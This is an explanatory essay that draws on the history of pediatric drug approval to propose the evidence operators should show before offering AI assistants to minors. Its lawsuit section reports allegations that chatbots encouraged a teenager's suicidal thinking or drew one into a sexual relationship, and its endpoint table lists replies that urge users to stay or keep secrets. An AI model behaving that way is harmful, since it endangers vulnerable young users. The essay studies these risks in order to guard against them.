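# What Evidence to Require Before Offering AI Assistants to Minors

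## How minors use AI assistants and how medicines are approved

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Companies build and test most assistants for adults, but many minors (people under 18) use them too. Medicines have a similar history. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers tested drugs on adults and doctors then gave them to children, sometimes with fatal results. Governments eventually required manufacturers to provide proof before selling a drug, and later added rules specifically for children. No comparably developed system exists for AI assistants, although legislators have begun to write rules for chatbots, such as California's Adam's Law.

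An operator is the company that makes an assistant available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. Before an operator offers its assistant to minors, someone, such as a regulator, a school district, or the operator's own safety staff, has to decide what it must prove. That decision is awkward because many minors already use such products, and a refusal will not by itself stop them.

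### How many minors use assistants, and for what

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that does not campaign, has some of the most useful American figures. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published its research in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026).

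Two American campaign groups have run newer surveys. Common Sense Media, which focuses on children's use of media, ran a survey that it describes as nationally representative and reported it in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed students in schools across the country, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the main results.

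| Source | Who answered | Share who use AI | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US adolescents, autumn 2025 | 64% | 57% to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Ofcom | UK minors from age 8, published May 2026 | 56% | 11% as someone to talk to or "as a friend" |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US minors from age 9, published October 2026 | 65% | Free-time use only |
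| NPR, on the JED Foundation's survey | 5,500 US students from age 9, published 2026 | 90% | Nearly two-thirds both for schoolwork and for company or in distress |

The evidence is clearest on schoolwork. One in ten American teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% have never used one for it, according to McClain and colleagues. This use has grown quickly. In 2024, 26% of US teenagers told Pew that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The figure is now 54%, but the newer question covers any chatbot, so some of the rise may come from the wording.

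Use for company and comfort is much harder to measure. Pew's 12% and the JED Foundation's two-thirds cannot both describe the same behaviour in the same population. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. Pew asked about "emotional support or advice", whereas the JED Foundation counted companionship and any use while stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. A student who asks ChatGPT the night before a chemistry test whether a failing grade would be a disaster might well answer no to Pew and yes to JED. Pew also recruited adolescents through their parents, which may have made some of them less willing to mention confiding in a chatbot. The two surveys were published at most about a year apart, which is too short a time to explain a fivefold difference on its own.

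A third widely circulated figure is that more than 70% of American teenagers turn to AI for companionship, according to a 2025 Common Sense Media study cited in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026). That study concerned AI companions, which are conversational AI systems that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship across conversations. California's definition of a companion chatbot can also include general assistants, so anyone who quotes a number for "companion" use has to check which products the respondents had in mind. Even the word "AI" is imprecise, since many of the children Ofcom spoke to did not distinguish between AI tools. For a regulator, the cautious reading is that at least one in ten adolescents has sought emotional support from a chatbot, and that the true share may be several times higher. Health questions are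 even harder to count because Pew did not report them separately from other searches for information.

The companies could settle much of this from their own records. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, it did not say how many of its users were under 18. Ortutay reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people, but that is an impression without a figure to support it.

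Age limits do little to keep children, meaning minors under 13, from using AI chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion. A quarter of those aged 9 to 12 use one at least weekly. Parents are not aware of all this use. In Pew's survey, about half of parents said their teenager uses chatbots, compared with 64% of teenagers who said they do.

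The JED Foundation also asked students about their mental health, and those who turn to AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor well-being and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students are more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the survey, thinks both may be true, based on preliminary data from other researchers. More surveys of the same kind, even much larger ones, will not settle the question.

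### How assistants reach minors

Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13 in their terms of use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a system that also estimates whether a user is under 18, based on signs such as the type of questions the person asks. The system automatically moves users it takes for minors, and anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, into a separate version of the product. OpenAI does not verify ages, as Ortutay points out, so an adolescent whom the system takes for an adult will get the adult product. As the rule is written, an 11-year-old whom the system correctly takes for a minor will get a product designed for ages 13 to 17.

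ChatGPT for Teens differs from the adult version in several ways. It restricts content on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sex. OpenAI's rules forbid the model to use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Study Mode guides students through problems by asking questions, and reminders direct users to it when they seem to want a finished assignment. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive notifications in some high-risk situations. Both parent and teenager have to agree to the link, so these controls only help families that set them up. OpenAI says it intends the product to be safe without them.

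As supporting evidence, OpenAI now publishes tests of its models against standards for under-18 users in its system cards, the documents in which a company reports how it tested a model. These tests cover difficult requests about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. They provide useful information about the model's replies, but they do not measure how using the product for a school year affects an adolescent. OpenAI also says an early evaluation of tools like Study Mode showed "promising gains" in learning. In October 2026, however, Common Sense Media said that some of OpenAI's protections do not work as intended, and urged the company to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

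Other companies have set different limits on minors' use. Anthropic set the minimum age for its Claude app at 18. In 2025, Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts. Character.AI, a service where users talk with fictional characters, ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits from several families. The three companies had broadly similar technology but no common standard of proof for these decisions.

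### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the product had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and had not directed him to help when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI expressed its condolences and announced new protections for minors. In court it argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence.

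The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over months of conversation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also say that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. One of their claims is strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. In its later answer to the court,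 it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and pointed to its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent.

A San Francisco judge ordered in January 2026 that the Raine case and a dozen others proceed together, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order is procedural, not a ruling on who is right. Most of the people in these cases were adults. Two of the eight cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers described in their request involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). More families have sued since, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible was still an open question when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on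 December 1, 2026.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under consumer protection and related laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises their main charge, which is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, including to parents, that its products were safe. The states say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, which OpenAI chose, were also misleading. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without adequate steps to find out which users are children. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026). Florida had sued in June on similar grounds. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal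 judge returned that case to state court in September, which again leaves the substance undecided.

In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. The Associated Press observed in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) that all of the incidents the states cite may date from before August 2026, when the teen version came out, which is a further difficulty for their case. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Neither side can settle this with the old conversations, because the product has changed since.

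Lawsuits can bring out internal documents and establish what happened to one person. But because they begin with a harm, they also cannot show how often it occurs among millions of users, or how many of those users the product helped.

### How a medicine gets approved

Drug regulators require evidence in a fixed order, most of it before a drug goes on sale. The American system, under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is typical. A company first studies a new compound in the laboratory and in animals to learn roughly what it does in the body and what dose is poisonous. It then sends the FDA those results and a plan for trials in people. If the agency does not object, the trials proceed in three phases.

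- **Phase 1** usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose step by step and watch for side effects.
- **Phase 2** brings in up to several hundred patients who have the disease. The purpose is to see whether the drug appears to work, and at which dose.
- **Phase 3** typically enrols between 300 and 3,000 patients and has to show with some confidence whether the drug works and what harm it does.

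Phase 3 normally relies on randomized trials, in which chance decides which participants receive the product. The others form a control group for comparison and receive an inactive copy (a placebo), the usual treatment or nothing. Randomization solves the problem in the JED Foundation's survey, which is that students who choose to confide in a chatbot may have been unhappier to begin with. If a coin toss decides who gets access, the two groups will be alike on average in their earlier mental health and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the access.

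Researchers also have to choose an endpoint, the outcome a study measures to decide whether a product works or causes harm. It might be the number of attacks in six months for an asthma drug, or students' scores on a test taken without the assistant for a homework assistant. Researchers name the main endpoint before the trial starts because if they measured twenty outcomes and picked one afterwards, they could often find one that looked like success.

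Once it has the results, the FDA makes a benefit-risk judgment. It decides whether the expected good outweighs the expected harm for a particular group of patients, given how serious their condition is, what other treatments exist and how uncertain the evidence remains. It has no single formula for this. If a hypothetical asthma drug kept 50 of every 1,000 patients out of hospital but caused serious liver injury in 2 of every 1,000, a regulator might well approve it for severe asthma that resists other drugs and refuse it for mild asthma that a safe inhaler already controls.

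The FDA therefore always approves a medicine for a particular use. The label, the official document that comes with the drug, states the condition, ages and doses for which the FDA approved it, and the known risks. American doctors can still legally prescribe an approved medicine for a condition or age group, or at a dose, that the label does not cover. This is called off-label use, and it is common, particularly for children, though the manufacturer may not promote it. A 10-year-old using a chatbot whose terms set a minimum age of 13 is in a similar position, except that no doctor has considered whether the product suits that child.

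The evidence described so far is premarket evidence, which must exist before release. Postmarket evidence comes from real use afterwards, and regulators need it because trials are too small to detect rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, there is about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) that none of them will be injured. The same drug would injure about 100 people in a million. Doctors, patients and manufacturers therefore report adverse events, which are harms that occur during use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. The FDA looks for patterns in these reports and can then require a further study, add a warning to the label or take steps to remove the drug from the market.

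## What happened when children took medicines tested on adults

American lawmakers wrote many of these rules after deaths that often included children. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug previously taken as tablets or powder. A liquid is easier for children to swallow. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The law did not require safety tests, and the company did not test the mixture for safety, even in animals. Of the 353 patients who took Elixir Sulfanilamide, 34 children and 71 adults died of kidney failure, as Yuan, Gao and colleagues recount in *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (2024).

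Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. They did not have to show that the drug worked or that anyone had tried it in children. Doctors' good experience with sulfanilamide came from a different product. An operator that adds a voice to an adult assistant to make it appeal to teenagers has a similar problem, because its evidence about the earlier version may not cover the change.

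### Chloramphenicol and gray baby syndrome

The antibiotic chloramphenicol, introduced in 1949, caused a slower disaster, and doctors had better reasons for giving it. By the mid-1950s penicillin could control many infections in hospital nurseries, but infections with gut bacteria such as *E. coli* were becoming more prominent. The Los Angeles County Hospital cared for more than 1,200 premature babies a year. *Safe and effective chloramphenicol dosages for premature infants*, a paper from its premature center, notes that these bacteria were most consistently sensitive to chloramphenicol.

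William Silverman's *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, available on Neonatology on the Web, describes how the practice spread. Silverman, a specialist in newborn care then working in New York, had helped organise a seminar in October 1956 at which Hattie Alexander, an authority on infectious disease at Columbia University, gave a short talk. She proposed a trial of three drugs, including chloramphenicol, in babies who weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The chloramphenicol dose would be 100 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, the same as for older infants and children. She never repeated the proposal in public, but doctors all over the United States began using chloramphenicol without the trial.

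Nurses and doctors then began to see a disorder they did not recognise. On the third or fourth day of life, babies developed swollen bellies and started vomiting. Their breathing became irregular, their skin turned gray as their circulation failed, and they died within hours.

The cause was that newborns clear chloramphenicol slowly. An adult's liver has an enzyme that attaches a sugar-like molecule to the drug, making it harmless and soluble in water, and the kidneys then pass it into the urine. Newborns have little of this enzyme, and their kidneys also excrete the drug slowly, as Beckers, Verbruggen and colleagues explain in *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU* (2026). Babies therefore received each dose before they had cleared the last one, and the drug built up. At high levels, chloramphenicol interferes with energy production inside cells and weakens the heart. The heart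 then sends less blood to the liver, which clears even less of the drug.

Dosing by weight could not prevent this. At a steady daily dose, the average level of a drug in the blood equals the dose divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each day. A doctor who scales an adult's or an older child's dose by weight corrects for size, but also assumes that clearance per kilogram is the same at every age. Fang, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Chloramphenicol-induced gray baby syndrome*, list the daily doses that specialists recommended from 1960, once they understood the problem:

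- 100 mg per kilogram for infants more than 30 days old
- 50 mg per kilogram for full-term newborns
- 25 mg per kilogram for premature babies in their first 30 days

If the doses were meant to produce the same blood level in each group, a premature baby clears only about a quarter as much of the drug per kilogram as an older infant. Suppose 100 mg per kilogram gives the older infant a level of 20 mg per litre, in the middle of the therapeutic range of 15 to 25. The same dose would eventually raise the premature baby's level to about 80, and gray baby syndrome generally appears above 50. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* reports that American product information still halves the daily dose for full-term newborns up to two weeks old.

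When doctors first gave chloramphenicol to newborns, nobody had studied how newborns metabolise any drug, according to *Learning Lessons from Adverse Drug Reactions in Children*. Doctors in Cincinnati reported three deaths in 1959, and within a year researchers had shown that newborns process the drug poorly. A small study measuring blood levels would probably have revealed that the drug was accumulating before nurseries across the country began using it.

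Doctors were slow to suspect the drug partly because there were several severe influenza epidemics in those years, and babies often died of pneumonia. In a controlled trial in Los Angeles, reported in 1959, babies who received chloramphenicol died at a substantially higher rate than untreated babies over the same period. Influenza could not explain the difference, since both groups were exposed to it. According to Neonatology on the Web, critics in the US Senate later attacked the trial for assigning babies to treatment at random, although it had ended the epidemic of chloramphenicol deaths.

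The syndrome's own death rate is less certain. Beckers and colleagues put it at up to 40%. Fang and colleagues found 19 published cases, and 6 of the 17 patients with a known outcome had died. But doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and several of these involved calculation errors or accidental poisoning, so the figures may not reflect the death rate in ordinary nurseries in the 1950s.

### Thalidomide and the "therapeutic orphans"

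Thalidomide did its worst damage before birth. Doctors in West Germany had prescribed it since 1957, often for nausea in pregnancy, and in September 1960 a company applied to sell it in the United States. The company had to supply results from American patients, so it sent 2.5 million tablets to 1,267 doctors, whom it called investigators. According to Neonatology on the Web, the company instructed salesmen in its manual to assure these doctors that "they need not report results if they don't want to".

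Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the thalidomide application at the FDA, read a letter in a British medical journal about possible nerve damage in adult users and began asking the company for more information. While she waited, reports linked the drug to severe limb deformities in newborns, and it came off the West German market in November 1961, after thousands of babies had been born with deformities. Thalidomide never won American approval, but patients had already taken some of the trial tablets. When the FDA tried to trace them, it found that hundreds of the investigators did not know which patients had received the drug, when, or at what dose.

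In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Requiring proof of effectiveness also helps protect patients, because no risk is worth taking for a drug that does nothing, and because researchers running a controlled trial have to follow a known group of patients and can record what goes wrong. But a trial that left out pregnant women would still have missed the birth defects thalidomide caused, and companies could meet the new standard for most drugs without enrolling any children.

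Before 1962, a drug label only had to describe what was in the package, according to *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)/Ethics Committees (ECs)* (Rose and Kummer, 2015). Afterwards it had to reflect what the company had proved, so manufacturers added disclaimers stating that they had not tested their drugs in children. Doctors still had to treat children's infections, and they usually used the same drugs. The stricter rules made the lack of evidence visible but gave no one a reason to produce it. In 1968 the pediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans".

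Companies also had reasons not to test medicines in children. *Controlled Trials in Children* (Thomson, Hartling and colleagues, 2010) mentions manufacturers' fear of greater liability, parents' reluctance to enrol their children in studies of unproven treatments, and the difficulty of finding enough patients with uncommon conditions. The United States began to pay for or compel pediatric drug studies only from 1997. The paper also points out that the laws behind these studies cover only medicines, and that in 2010 nothing equivalent applied to behavioural or social programmes for children. An AI homework assistant is arguably more like those programmes than like a medicine.

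A minimum age in a chatbot's terms of use can work much like the disclaimers. It gives the company a possible defence in court, while younger children keep using the product.

### How common off-label use is now

Off-label prescribing for children is still routine. *Pediatric Drug Development* (Domingues, Jarak and colleagues, 2023) gives ranges from earlier research. Yuan and colleagues pooled 45 studies of children in hospital. Some of these studies also counted unlicensed medicines, which no regulator has authorised for sale.

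| Patients | Prescriptions | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | Off-label | 2.7–51.2% | Domingues and colleagues |
| Inpatients | Off-label | 9.0–79.0% | Domingues and colleagues |
| Newborns | Off-label | At least 26% | Domingues and colleagues |
| Children in hospital, pooled | Off-label | 46% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Children in hospital, pooled | Off-label or unlicensed | 56% | Yuan and colleagues |

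The figure for newborns is a minimum, and the rates in some units are much higher. Two of the older studies in Yuan and colleagues' review, from newborn intensive care units in the United Kingdom and Israel, found that about 65% and 76% of prescriptions were off-label or unlicensed.

The average off-label rates do not mean much because the rates varied so widely between studies. The hospital studies reported rates from about 10% to 87%, and chance explains almost none of that spread. Yuan and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with certain results were more likely to be published. Only two of the 45 studies came from North America.

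Some of the variation comes from how researchers count off-label use. The definition can also cover the route and dosing frequency, and labels differ between countries, so the same tablet might be on-label for a 6-year-old in one country and off-label in another. The rest probably reflects real differences between patients. Outpatients mostly need common medicines that companies have had some reason to test in children, while children in hospital are sicker and need more specialised ones. Newborns are few, fragile and hard to study, and their ability to process drugs changes quickly.

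Off-label prescribing is also not necessarily careless. Approval for children can come more than a decade after approval for adults, and good evidence may exist well before the label changes. Doctors often have no other option, so professional bodies in the United States and Europe have published guidance on off-label prescribing, according to *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years* (Arnadottir, Luc and colleagues, 2022).

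### What is known about the harms

There is surprisingly little evidence on harm, given how common the practice is. Yuan and colleagues write that off-label and unlicensed prescriptions present significant risks to children, but they counted prescriptions rather than injuries. Domingues and colleagues say more cautiously that off-label use could cause adverse events or fail to help. Neither review provides a rate of harm that a regulator could weigh against the benefits.

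It would be difficult to measure how often off-label prescriptions harm children. Doctors prescribe off-label most often for the sickest children, who are more likely to have complications whatever they take. In a simple comparison, some of the damage done by the illness would therefore appear to come from the prescriptions. Some harms also go unnoticed. If a child's dose is too low because a doctor extrapolated badly from adults, the treatment fails and everyone may conclude that the disease was hard to treat.

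The best evidence concerns particular drugs. Aspirin, one of the most widely used adult medicines, is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and life-threatening disease of the liver and brain that mostly affects children recovering from viral infections. Beckers and colleagues cite a finding that more than 80% of children with the syndrome had taken aspirin in the three weeks before it began. That figure alone proves little, because parents routinely gave aspirin for fever and many healthy children had presumably taken it too. Stronger evidence is that cases fell in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland as children's use of aspirin declined from the 1980s onward. Researchers still do not know the exact mechanism. Doctors now avoid aspirin for children with suspected viral infections but rely on it for Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, so a total ban on giving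 it to children would have been a mistake.

### The harm of withholding a useful treatment

Doctors made both errors with oxygen for premature babies. In the 1940s American nurseries began giving extra oxygen routinely, because the babies breathed more normally with it. Too much oxygen damaged the growing blood vessels of the retina and blinded about 8,000 children, according to Lussky, Cifuentes and Siddappa (2005), in *A History of Neonatal Medicine*; Silverman puts the number at 10,000. A controlled trial in 1953 and 1954 confirmed the cause, and doctors sharply reduced their use of oxygen. Lussky and colleagues report that more babies then died of breathing failure and more of the survivors had cerebral palsy.

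The size of this second harm is uncertain. Silverman writes in his notes, also in Neonatology on the Web, that influenza and the deaths from chloramphenicol and another antibacterial drug, sulfisoxazole, make the mortality figures for those years hard to interpret. He also explains that doctors had little guidance on how far to cut oxygen because the trial had not randomly assigned babies to particular concentrations below 50%. Its conclusions about safe concentrations came from analysis after the fact. Doctors had learned that a lot of oxygen was dangerous, but they restricted it without knowing how much babies needed.

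Childhood cancer provides the strongest case for using medicines before anyone has tested them in children. Specialists treated children off-label with chemotherapy drugs approved for adults, trying new doses and combinations. In the late twentieth century, survival in the most common childhood leukemia rose by roughly 10% each decade, and it is now as high as 90%, according to Rose and Kummer. Many of the older drugs still have no approval for children. If a rule had forbidden doctors to give children any drug without pediatric evidence, thousands more children would have died.

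Wrongly allowing a product is easier to notice than wrongly withholding it. If a drug poisons a child, somebody may eventually notice and report it, but the death of a child who needed a drug that a regulator held back looks like any other death from the disease. Similarly, if a regulator keeps a good homework assistant away from 15-year-olds, nobody will report the algebra they did not learn. Anyone who decides only on the basis of reported harms will therefore tend to refuse too often, at least once a product has attracted attention.

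### Why years of use taught doctors so little

Thousands of doctors, each treating children for years, often failed to work out between them which drugs were safe. A simple calculation shows why. In a hypothetical nursery that treats 20 very small babies a year, of whom 20% die whatever the doctors do, a new drug that raised the risk to 30% would increase the average number of deaths from four a year to six. But even without the drug, the nursery would have six or more deaths in about one year out of five by chance, so a bad year would not look suspicious. Across 500 such nurseries, the drug would kill about 1,000 extra babies a year. Anyone who had the figures from all the nurseries and knew how many deaths to expect without the drug would easily have noticed, but nobody had both.

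Doctors who did compare results often used groups of babies that were not comparable. In 1953 a doctor in North Carolina reported that all 18 newborns he had treated for breathing trouble with a detergent mist had recovered, while 64% of 45 babies with similar symptoms had died in nearby hospitals. But the diagnosis covered a range of conditions, and his patients may have been less ill. Newspapers and magazines publicised the cure, and parents began to demand it. Silverman and his colleagues then ran a controlled trial with 200 infants and found no benefit. A representative of the manufacturer told Silverman, "It won't hurt our sales", and hospitals went on using mist for years.

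Even careful doctors could miss a treatment's harm by watching the wrong outcome. Babies Hospital in New York, where Silverman worked, had given premature babies penicillin and sulfisoxazole to prevent infection for a year and a half, with no sign of trouble. In 1954 the doctors compared this combination with a newer drug, expecting little difference. The babies on the old treatment had fewer infections, but far more of them died. A doctor who counted only infections would have thought the old treatment a success. Among the babies who died, those on the old treatment had kernicterus, a form of brain damage caused by jaundice, nine times as often. The trial had detected a harm that nobody was looking for, and researchers could not explain it until 1959, when they discovered that sulfisoxazole released the yellow pigment of jaundice from the protein that normally holds it in the blood, which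 allowed it to enter the brain.

An operator today can have records of millions of conversations, far more data than any of these doctors had. But if it releases an assistant to every teenager at once, it will also have no comparison group. And if it counts finished assignments, it may make the same mistake as a doctor who counts infections.

The cancer specialists did learn from off-label use, because they studied it in clinical trials. Rose and Kummer note that almost all children with cancer are treated within such trials, in which a written protocol sets out what each patient will get so that doctors can compare the results. The first children to receive these drugs took a risk much like that of the newborns who received chloramphenicol, but the cancer specialists could find out whether the benefits justified the risk.

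## Deciding what must be shown, and what adult evidence can supply

An operator needs a written protocol, as the cancer specialists had, before it tests an assistant for minors. The protocol has to state who will use the product and for what, which benefits the operator claims, which harms are plausible, and how to measure those benefits and harms. A regulator needs this information to work out how much of the evidence already exists from adults.

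Suppose an operator wants to sell a homework assistant for ages 13 to 17, built on a model it already offers to adults. The assistant explains problems step by step, comments on essays and sets practice questions. It can speak as well as write, and it remembers earlier conversations, so in March it can return to the fractions a student got wrong in October. The operator expects 200,000 users in the first school year.

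### Intended and actual uses

The operator would list explanations, feedback on drafts, practice and revision plans as the assistant's uses, but surveys suggest that some students would also bring it personal problems. Pew's figures imply that about 19% of the American adolescents who use chatbots (12% out of 64%) have turned to one for emotional support or advice. If the invented assistant's users behaved the same way, some 37,500 of them would do so at some point. The number would be lower if students used a school tool only for schoolwork, but it could be higher if the assistant's voice and its memory of last week's conversation encouraged more of them to confide in it.

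Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a synthesis of developmental research and consultations with experts and companies, argues for judging a product by its behavior, because a tool for teenagers can gradually become intimate if its defaults reward frequent use and agreement. She cites a British survey in which 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds said chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. Many of these children also need extra help with schoolwork, so the operator of a homework assistant can hardly treat them as marginal.

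A realistic list of uses for the invented assistant would therefore include students having it write a whole assignment, seeking comfort the night before an exam, asking about sex and health, chatting out of boredom, and requesting insults to use against a classmate. It would also include a younger brother using the same account. The operator should have to show a benefit only for the uses it advertises, but look for harm in every common use and in rare uses where a bad reply could be disastrous.

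Such a list can never be complete, since people can talk to a general-purpose assistant about anything. But the operator can see how adults use the same model and rank those uses by how often they occur and how badly they could go. It can also block some uses that it has no way to test, such as romantic role-play, whereas a drug company has no comparable power over what a doctor prescribes.

### Dividing the users by age

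Drug regulators divide minors into age bands because a newborn's body handles a medicine differently from a 10-year-old's. Domingues and colleagues describe the international scheme: newborns up to 27 days (with a separate band for premature babies), infants and toddlers up to 23 months, children from 2 to 11, and adolescents from 12 to between 16 and 18, depending on region. They add that development overlaps considerably across these bands. The American Academy of Pediatrics further divides adolescence into ages 11 to 14, 15 to 17 and 18 to 21.

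The usual age boundaries for chatbots, 13 and 18, which Neugnot-Cerioli also uses, come from platforms' own rules and from legal protections that last until 18. No abrupt change in the brain at 13 makes a chatbot suitable.

There is better evidence for treating adolescents as a group differently from adults. According to the research Neugnot-Cerioli summarises, the brain systems that respond to reward and emotion mature earlier than those that support impulse control and long-term planning. Adolescents reason well in neutral situations but appear more prone to take risks when other people's reactions, strong feelings or immediate rewards are involved. If so, how much they differ from adults depends on what they use the assistant for. A 14-year-old may judge an answer about photosynthesis much as an adult would but, after a quarrel with a friend, may be far more easily swayed than an adult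 by an assistant that warmly agrees with everything.

She also argues that adolescents learn to get on with people partly through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and that an agreeable, always-available chatbot could leave them with less practice at this. The argument is plausible, and the experts she consulted largely agree with it. But the claim about chatbots is still a hypothesis, because research on their long-term effects has not kept up with their adoption.

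For the invented assistant, the operator might use three bands:

- **Ages 15 to 17**, who are mostly in high school and preparing for exams that matter.
- **Ages 13 and 14**, who study simpler material and have less practice in judging advice.
- **Ages 10 to 12**, for whom the operator does not intend the product but who will use it anyway, as the surveys of younger children show.

The operator needs to know what happens when 11-year-olds use the assistant, but it does not need to prove that the assistant teaches them anything. The boundary at 15 follows the pediatricians' scheme and the school system more than any sharp change in development, so the operator should also look at results by single year of age, in case the boundary is in the wrong place. More age bands would not necessarily be better, because each band needs enough students of its own. If a trial needs 1,000 students to produce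 a clear result, equally clear results for each of four bands will need about 4,000.

### Benefits, harms and endpoints

The claimed benefit of the invented assistant is that students understand their subjects better. For harms, the operator can start with a published list. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of minors and AI using a taxonomy called Youth-Centered GAI Risks (YAIR), which contains 84 risks in six categories: behavioural and social development, mental wellbeing, toxicity (harmful content), misuse and exploitation, bias, and privacy. Some problems in the studies did not fit any of these, so the review added categories such as system reliability, which for a homework assistant would include wrong answers.

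A taxonomy is a checklist and does not show how often anything happens. Saha and colleagues recorded whether each risk had been observed by researchers, worried participants or was expected by the researchers. All three can justify an entry on the operator's list, but only observed harms give any idea of frequency. Several of the observations are directly relevant to homework. Children asked AI for complete answers before attempting a problem, and in some classrooms, quiet students asked their teachers even fewer questions.

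The review also found that few of the proposed safeguards had been evaluated, and that evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. For example, a filter might catch 95% of messages about self-harm in a test, but that result wouldn't show whether fewer students come to harm. Each item on the list therefore needs two endpoints where possible, one measured in the assistant's replies and one in the students. The following would be reasonable for the invented assistant.

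| Benefit or harm | Endpoint in the replies | Endpoint in the students |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding of mathematics (claimed benefit) | Share of explanations free of errors | Score on a test taken without the assistant after 12 weeks |
| Less practice in reasoning (development) | Share of requests for a finished assignment that the assistant fulfils | The same test score, if it is lower than in a comparison group |
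| Dependence and less contact with people (development) | Share of replies that urge a user to stay or to keep a secret | Hours a week with friends; distress during a week without access |
| Worse distress (mental wellbeing) | Share of suicidal messages answered without a referral to human help | Score on a depression questionnaire; episodes of self-harm |
| Sexual or violent material (toxicity) | Share of replies that contain it | Share of students who report seeing something upsetting |
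| Help with bullying (misuse) | Share of such requests that the assistant fulfils | Incidents that schools record |
| Worse teaching for some students (bias) | Gap in error rates between standard and second-language English | Gap in test gains between the same groups |
| Exposure of secrets (privacy) | Share of deleted disclosures that later resurface | Share of students whose private information reached someone else |

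Time spent with the assistant is the easiest thing for the operator to measure, but this list leaves it out because it could indicate either benefit or harm. Forty minutes a day may mean that a student is working hard, that the explanations are too long, or that the student is lonely. The test score is easier to interpret, because the operator can claim success only if it rises, and a fall would reveal that students were letting the assistant think for them.

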